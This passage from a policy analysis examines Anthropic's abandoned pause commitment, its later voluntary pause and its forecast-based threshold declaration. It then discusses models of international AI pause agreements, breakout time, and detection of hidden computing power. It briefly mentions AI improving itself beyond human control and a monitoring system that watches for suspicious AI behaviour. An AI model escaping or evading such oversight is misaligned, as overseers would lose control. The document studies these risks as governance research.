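If the safeguards are late, a developer can stop until they are ready. This works however short the warning is, as long as the developer learns that the safeguards are needed before the harm begins. Anthropic's old policy implied that it would stop. The company had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

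Anthropic dropped the implied promise on 24 February 2026, for two main reasons, as summarised by Williams and Freund. First, the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic paused alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it into very costly safeguards or a pause.

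The second reason affects testing directly. Evaluators decide how hard to push a model, and managers decide how to interpret an ambiguous score. If one conclusion could halt the company, both groups are under pressure to avoid it, and more frequent tests don't remove that pressure.

The old promise always had exceptions. In the first version, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went much further, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without taking equivalent measures. If Anthropic did so, it would also make the case to the US government for regulation.

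Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and adopts stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It keeps ASL-3 whatever its rivals do. It now recommends security against attacks by states for the whole industry.

### What the critics and GovAI made of the change

Many people had understood the promise as binding, and thezvi writes that some of them had relied on it when making important decisions. thezvi also objects that the new policy contains no test a model has to pass before release. Anthropic needs a "strong argument" that its models are safe, but it decides for itself whether the argument is strong, and a company can always convince itself if enough is at stake. The policy also no longer requires Anthropic to keep itself able to pause, and a company that hasn't prepared for a pause may be unable to carry one out when it wants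 to.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change and became more positive, but they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Deploying a model in breach of the old promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have credibly signalled that the company took the danger seriously. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is too high and then explains why it is going ahead.

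They were less worried than other critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. As they see it, the company had three options:

- It could keep the promise and really pause, in which case it would fall behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause. It would then have a reason to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even if they added a lot.
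- It could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks.

They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They argue that if the real problem is that no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

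A promise can also be useful before it falls due, which this comparison leaves out. Even supporters of the change credit the old policy with getting many parts of Anthropic to work on jailbreak resistance, which might otherwise have remained a priority for only a few. The Roadmap is supposed to create the same pressure without the threat of a pause if the work is late.

### Stopping without a promise

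Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced a pause anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic mainly wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

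Eadicicco (2026) reported the same day, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The new policy permits this. In April Anthropic had added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

These decisions weaken the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping alone, but the training delay was short. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds 6–12 months. By those figures, a seven-month pause, the time it took to build ASL-3, would normally use up the whole lead over American rivals and much or all of the lead over Chinese ones.

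Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost.

A voluntary pause is also hard for outsiders to plan around. Under the old policy, they could at least read the thresholds at which Anthropic was supposed to stop. In November, they learned about the higher standard for training the next model only after the company had decided to delay that model.

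### Acting on a forecast

A developer can also act before any model has crossed the threshold, because it expects one to. In Shah and colleagues' procedure, for example, a developer forecasts when its models will reach a dangerous score and prepares safeguards by then. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 is another example.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the rate of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The doubling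 need not have happened yet, because it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" it.

The declaration appeared in a document for investors, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner compares it with the earlier versions and with a report on a new model:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
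- **2 November:** It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **9 November:** In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, but that the assessment was uncertain.
- **10 November:** It told investors that it had now met the threshold. It based this on how fast it was progressing overall and on the models it expected to build, not on its current ones.

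The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

Zinner gives the main argument for counting expectations, which is that much of the evidence about acceleration arrives late. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the models being tested is already finished.

The dispute over Anthropic's August report is an example. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up was just under a factor of two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. METR found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The researchers were still discussing July's models in November. If Anthropic had waited for them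 to agree, it would have been deciding about models that were already out of date.

However, outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw a great deal of internal evidence, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things. A developer could also put off expensive safeguards by predicting that the threshold is still far away, and outsiders could not easily prove it wrong.

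In this case Anthropic predicted the opposite, but the declaration committed it to fairly little. Its policy calls for security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and an "eyes on everything" system that records critical AI development and looks for suspicious behaviour by people or AI. The more demanding measures are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. thezvi considers the planned measures worthwhile but thinks they miss the central danger of automated research, that AI might improve itself too fast for people to keep control. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

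Anthropic declared a threshold crossed after such a declaration had stopped implying a pause, which fits the company's argument about incentives. But this is only one case, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to tell investors about major risks. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### What this leaves for periodic tests

Under an ordinary threshold commitment, a developer waits for a test result before it acts. Anthropic's declaration did not depend on one. The company judged that its newest model had not met the threshold, and the next day it declared the threshold met. A negative result for one model is therefore no longer enough to conclude that the company has no reason to act.

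Tests now also matter less in deciding when to protect against known chemical and biological weapons. thezvi reads the new policy as requiring ASL-3 protections for essentially all of Anthropic's future models. If so, testing for that threshold again would not change whether those protections apply.

Forecasts still depend on tests. A forecaster extrapolates from a series of past results, and an old series will miss a recent acceleration. Tests can also show that a capability is arriving sooner than forecast. If a developer expects a capability in a year and plans its safeguards accordingly, a test after three months may show that the developer has much less time. The testing interval determines how long the developer keeps working to the wrong schedule.

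For outsiders, the change resembles the IAEA's move from fixed goals to separate plans for each state. They can see whether a test took place on time, but to judge a forecast they would need data that developers have commercial reasons to keep secret.

### The case against early alarms

Except for stopping, all these remedies make the developer act earlier, on weaker evidence. Some alarms will be false and others will be right but early, and for a while nobody will be able to tell which are which. Anthropic was in that position for more than nine months after it activated ASL-3.

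Safeguards also draw on the same limited staff. A security team that concentrates on preventing the theft of model weights has less time for other threats, and a developer that makes one kind of misuse extremely difficult may neglect several others. Responding to an early warning about the wrong danger could therefore leave a company less safe.

A company that repeatedly announces thresholds may also lose credibility if nothing bad happens, and governments and rivals may stop listening. Any alarm early enough to leave time for new laws may come too early to persuade anyone to pass them. Critics of unilateral pauses add that a company will look alarmist if it stops on evidence others find unconvincing, while its competitors will find it easier to recruit and raise money. Williams and Freund, however, think a pause could have prompted others to act. Anthropic's delay is too recent to settle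 the matter.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the developer has promised to do in response. If the promise is to write a report, a false alarm wastes some staff time. If it is to switch on classifiers, a false alarm inconveniences customers until the company switches the classifiers off again. If it is to stop training until the weights are safe from theft by states, a false alarm could make the company lose its lead, so the company has much more reason to demand strong evidence first. But safeguards against such theft also take the longest to build, so they are where the company most needs an early warning.

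## Agreements between states and the time left to answer a breach

A country that pauses AI development alone risks falling behind, just as a company does. Several researchers have therefore proposed that the leading AI powers pause together. Each would still fear that another was continuing development in secret, so each would need to detect a breach and respond before the violator had gained much from it.

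No such agreement exists yet. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that a summit in September 2026 produced no major breakthroughs, although the two countries agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and on talks about AI in November. After their presidents met again that month, the US treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither step limits AI development, so estimates of how much time an agreement would leave to answer a breach come from models and proposals.

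### How the leader and the follower advance

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower. Gan had in mind plans like one from the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Its research speeds up as its AI improves and as it gets more computing power, which doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year.

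The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

### Why a six-month lead can last a year

If the leader stops, the follower takes more than six months to catch up, because it has less and less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Near the end, it has to rely on its own, slower research.

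Gan derives the effect from a simplified version in which the follower's own research has a constant speed *a*. Once the leader stops, the gap *G* shrinks at a rate of *a* + *δG*, where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower catches up after ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* = *δG*/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. The ratio of this catch-up time to the lead in months is (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. Without diffusion, the catch-up time equals the lead. If diffusion provides about 80% of the follower's progress, *u* is about 3.9 and catching up takes twice as long as the lead.

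In the full model, where research accelerates, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took this figure and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project rather than measuring them, and calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. In the simplified version, diffusion would have to provide 94% of the follower's progress if the lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight.

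### A deadline that moves closer

Suppose both countries pause for three years and the follower secretly resumes its research. To restart while it is still ahead, the leader must detect the breach and get its own programme running again in less time than the follower needs to catch up, unless the pause is due to end sooner. This resembles Weiss's test of whether a nuclear warning is timely, with a restart of research in place of a diplomatic response.

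If the leader needs eight months to detect the breach and one month to restart, it will have restarted three months before the follower catches up. But after a year of compliance, the same nine months are too long, because the catch-up time has fallen to 8.61 months. After two years, it is 5.74 months.

Neither country's AI has improved in the meantime, so the gap between them looks the same. But both have kept adding computing power, and a secret programme that starts later can use more of it. If inspections every six months never missed anything, they would detect any breach in the first year several months before the follower could overtake the leader. But after two years, a follower that resumed research just after one inspection could overtake the leader before the next.

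### How much monitoring the countries would pay for

Detecting a breach in time is only useful if both countries accept the monitoring it takes. To find out whether they would, Gan assigns each country a payoff for every outcome, combining the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the value of strategic control and the cost of development:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 for a country that advances while the other does nothing
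- 0.6 for a country that does nothing while the other advances

Gan measures monitoring by the average number of findings it would produce per month if a country were cheating. The findings come at random times. If one comes early enough, the other country restarts, which leads to a race.

A country that complies is 1.5 units better off than it would be in a race. A country that cheats is 2.2 units better off than in a race if nobody finds out in time, and no better off otherwise. On average, then, cheating is no better than complying as long as the chance of getting away with it is at most 1.5/2.2, or about 68%. If monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month and there are *w* months in which to catch the cheat, that chance is e^(−*mw*). So *mw* has to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), about 0.383, which means that halving the time available doubles the number of findings needed per month.

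Gan calls *w* the response window, although it starts when the breach occurs, not when it is discovered. It equals the catch-up time minus the time needed to restart. In the main example, the restart time is zero.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff, by 27 units per monthly finding. Pausing together is worth only 1.5 units more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. That rate is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.89 months.

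| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough inspection could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

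If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain supportable until month 31.8. By then, the three-year pause would be so near its end that a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to the pause. A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart, the agreement stops being supportable at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. If the leader needs two months, that happens at month 10.9.

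The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and to verify it. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk assumed in the payoffs, which raises the value of pausing together from 2.5 to 2.6. The follower still catches up just as fast, but cheating becomes less tempting relative to pausing, and each country will spend more on monitoring. A window of 5.44 months is then enough, and the agreement remains supportable until month 25.5.

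### What Gan assumed

Gan calls the calibration illustrative and warns that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The speed of AI progress comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the growth in computing power is an assumption. Gan writes that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The monitoring cost of 27 is not the price of any real inspection system.

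Gan assumes the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrank as computing power grew, the agreement might last only until month 12.4. The example also assumes a clear leader. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the assumed monitoring cost the agreement could never start.

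Being overtaken may also matter less than Gan assumes. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, even if it does nothing until its scheduled restart after 36 months. The breach is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before either side reaches the top.

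The general pattern is more reliable than the dates. As long as the follower's computing power grows while neither country's AI advances, the time the follower needs to catch up must fall. An agreement that also stopped the growth in computing power would remove the cause of that fall.

### A pause defined by breakout time

Gan takes the level at which the countries pause as given, but they could also choose it so that a violator would need a long time to reach a dangerous capability. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) define breakout time for AI as how long an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited activity. They list as open questions how long it needs to be and how to lengthen it.

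A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before the summit, would limit AI to a level from which a skilled team with ample resources would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous capability. A capability counts as dangerous if it lets AI improve itself without human help or enables attacks with biological weapons. The precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and its one-year breakout time.

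One objection to limits set just below the dangerous level is that existing models help to build their successors. Going from 80% of the dangerous level to 100% would therefore take less time than going from 60% to 80%. A harmless model could still bring a violator so close to the dangerous level that nobody would notice the breach in time.

The author sets the target at two to three years to be confident that slow institutions will have at least one year to react. If the estimate is three times too long, a pause designed for three years leaves one year, while a pause designed for one year leaves four months. The author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary, but notes that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year.

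Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only less capable models or by allowing each developer fewer chips. They could also adjust these limits later. For example, if someone leaked a more efficient way to train AI, the authority in charge could lower the permitted capability level and order the destruction of the most capable models' weights.

Two to three years is a demanding target. The author thinks AI is only one to two years from fully improving itself at the current pace, and would therefore delete some of the best existing models, including GPT-6. Even then, a violator could start from the best open-weight models, which anyone may already have copied.

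Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider a more drastic way to gain time: dismantling the existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. It might then take a violator a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They decided against this because it would also end the safe use of existing AI. Their draft treaty lets the chips keep running but bans large training runs and some research, and inspectors would monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip. They accept that a country might advance quickly if it openly abandoned the treaty, and they rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules.

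### Four months' notice

A country can also leave an agreement openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends letting countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for the largest permitted training run and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free of the agreement by the time the data centre was finished. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre would take 12 months, but Finke uses the four-month figure.

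This assumes that construction doesn't get faster, and that members can neither foresee nor prevent the outsider getting the chips. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Finke uses for comparison. Notice periods in arms treaties range from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months in their draft.

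### Why the three durations differ

| Duration | What it measures | How its author arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, falling to 5.74 after two years (Gan) | How long a follower needs to overtake a paused leader | A scenario's lead and catch-up time, with growing computing power |
| At least two to three years (September 2026 proposal) | How long a violator needs to get from permitted AI to a dangerous capability | One year for institutions to react, plus a margin for error |
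| Four months (Finke) | How long a country remains bound after giving notice | The fastest construction of a frontier data centre |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Gan calculates how long a follower would take to overtake a paused leader under given assumptions, whereas the September proposal sets a target for how long it should take to reach a dangerous capability. A follower could overtake the leader within a year while both were still years away from that capability.

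A longer breakout time makes everyone safer because it gives others more time to act, whereas a longer notice period protects the countries that stay in the agreement but holds back the one that leaves while an outsider catches up.

The durations can also conflict within a single agreement. If Gan's leader had to give four months' notice before restarting, the wait would use up a third of the follower's catch-up time at the beginning of the pause and about 70% of it after two years. Twelve months' notice would use up all of it from the start. An agreement could avoid this by letting a country restart at once if the other breaks the rules, but the two might then disagree about whether the rules had been broken.

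### Finding hidden computing power

A long breakout time is of little use if nobody notices that a breach has begun. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine what it would take to enforce an agreement that limits AI by controlling chips. Inspectors would have to prevent the misuse of chips they already monitor, track new chips, and find existing chips that a country has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as AI comes to need less computing power.

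New chips are comparatively easy to track because so few companies can make them, and governments could halt production if necessary. Hidden chips have to be detected by outward signs such as power use and cooling, which are harder to spot at smaller data centres. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with the power of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and one with the power of 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

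In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. If someone did, even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that inspectors might be unable to trace about a million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to an owner.

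Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the size at which facilities become hard to find even if no one is hiding them. This is why they would restrict research on more efficient training, although they normally consider such restrictions a bad idea.

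Gan's example holds the cost of monitoring constant. If hidden facilities became harder to find, the same chance of detection would cost more, and the agreement would become unsupportable sooner.

The limit of 10,000 H100s comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The search is also easier if new chips cannot reach hidden sites, because inspectors would then have to find the existing sites only once, when the agreement begins.

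### Secrecy and trust

Inspectors who can confirm that a rival is complying may also learn things the rival has good reason to keep secret. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's view that arms control agreements are rare for this reason. Gan's monitoring cost covers resources but not this loss of security. If it included both, countries would accept less monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner or never begin.

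Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they don't think declarations alone would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Their proposal would therefore let each country use its own intelligence services as well as inspections. Chips that can report how they are being used might eventually make inspections less intrusive, but the technology is at an early stage.

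Gan's standard for deterrence is also low. At the start of the pause, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would catch only about 32% of secret programmes in time. That would deter governments that weigh gains and losses as Gan assumes, but a government that decided to cheat anyway would probably succeed. Catching 90%, the IAEA's higher target, would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

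### What happens after detection

Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse what happens after detection. Finke assumes that a country that breaks the rules risks little more than its reputation. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and if necessary go on to disrupt the offending project.

Sanctions may come too late. The first UN sanctions on Iran came more than four years after the discovery of Natanz, longer than even the September proposal's three years. In Gan's example, the agreement could not start if the leader needed more than about five months to respond, because the 12-month catch-up time must cover both that delay and the 6.89-month critical window.

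The leader in Gan's analysis can respond faster because it needs no allies to restart its own research. But restarting ends the pause and begins the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, so the leader may hesitate. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of the underlying scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather be overtaken than restart, so its threat to restart does not deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous. On those figures, the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

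### Whether anyone can estimate AI breakout

Nobody can calculate a breakout time for AI the way negotiators did for Iran, and a single discovery could shorten it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of seven, which is about two years of ordinary progress.

The September proposal includes a margin for error to allow for this, but nobody knows whether a factor of three is enough. Scher and colleagues treat the uncertainty as a reason to set strict limits early. Such limits protect against overestimating the breakout time, but they also mean giving up more useful AI for a danger that might have been further away.

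Governments may still be able to tell which measures would give them more time, even if they cannot say how much they have. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. These figures depend on the same uncertain inputs, but either measure gives the leader longer to respond.
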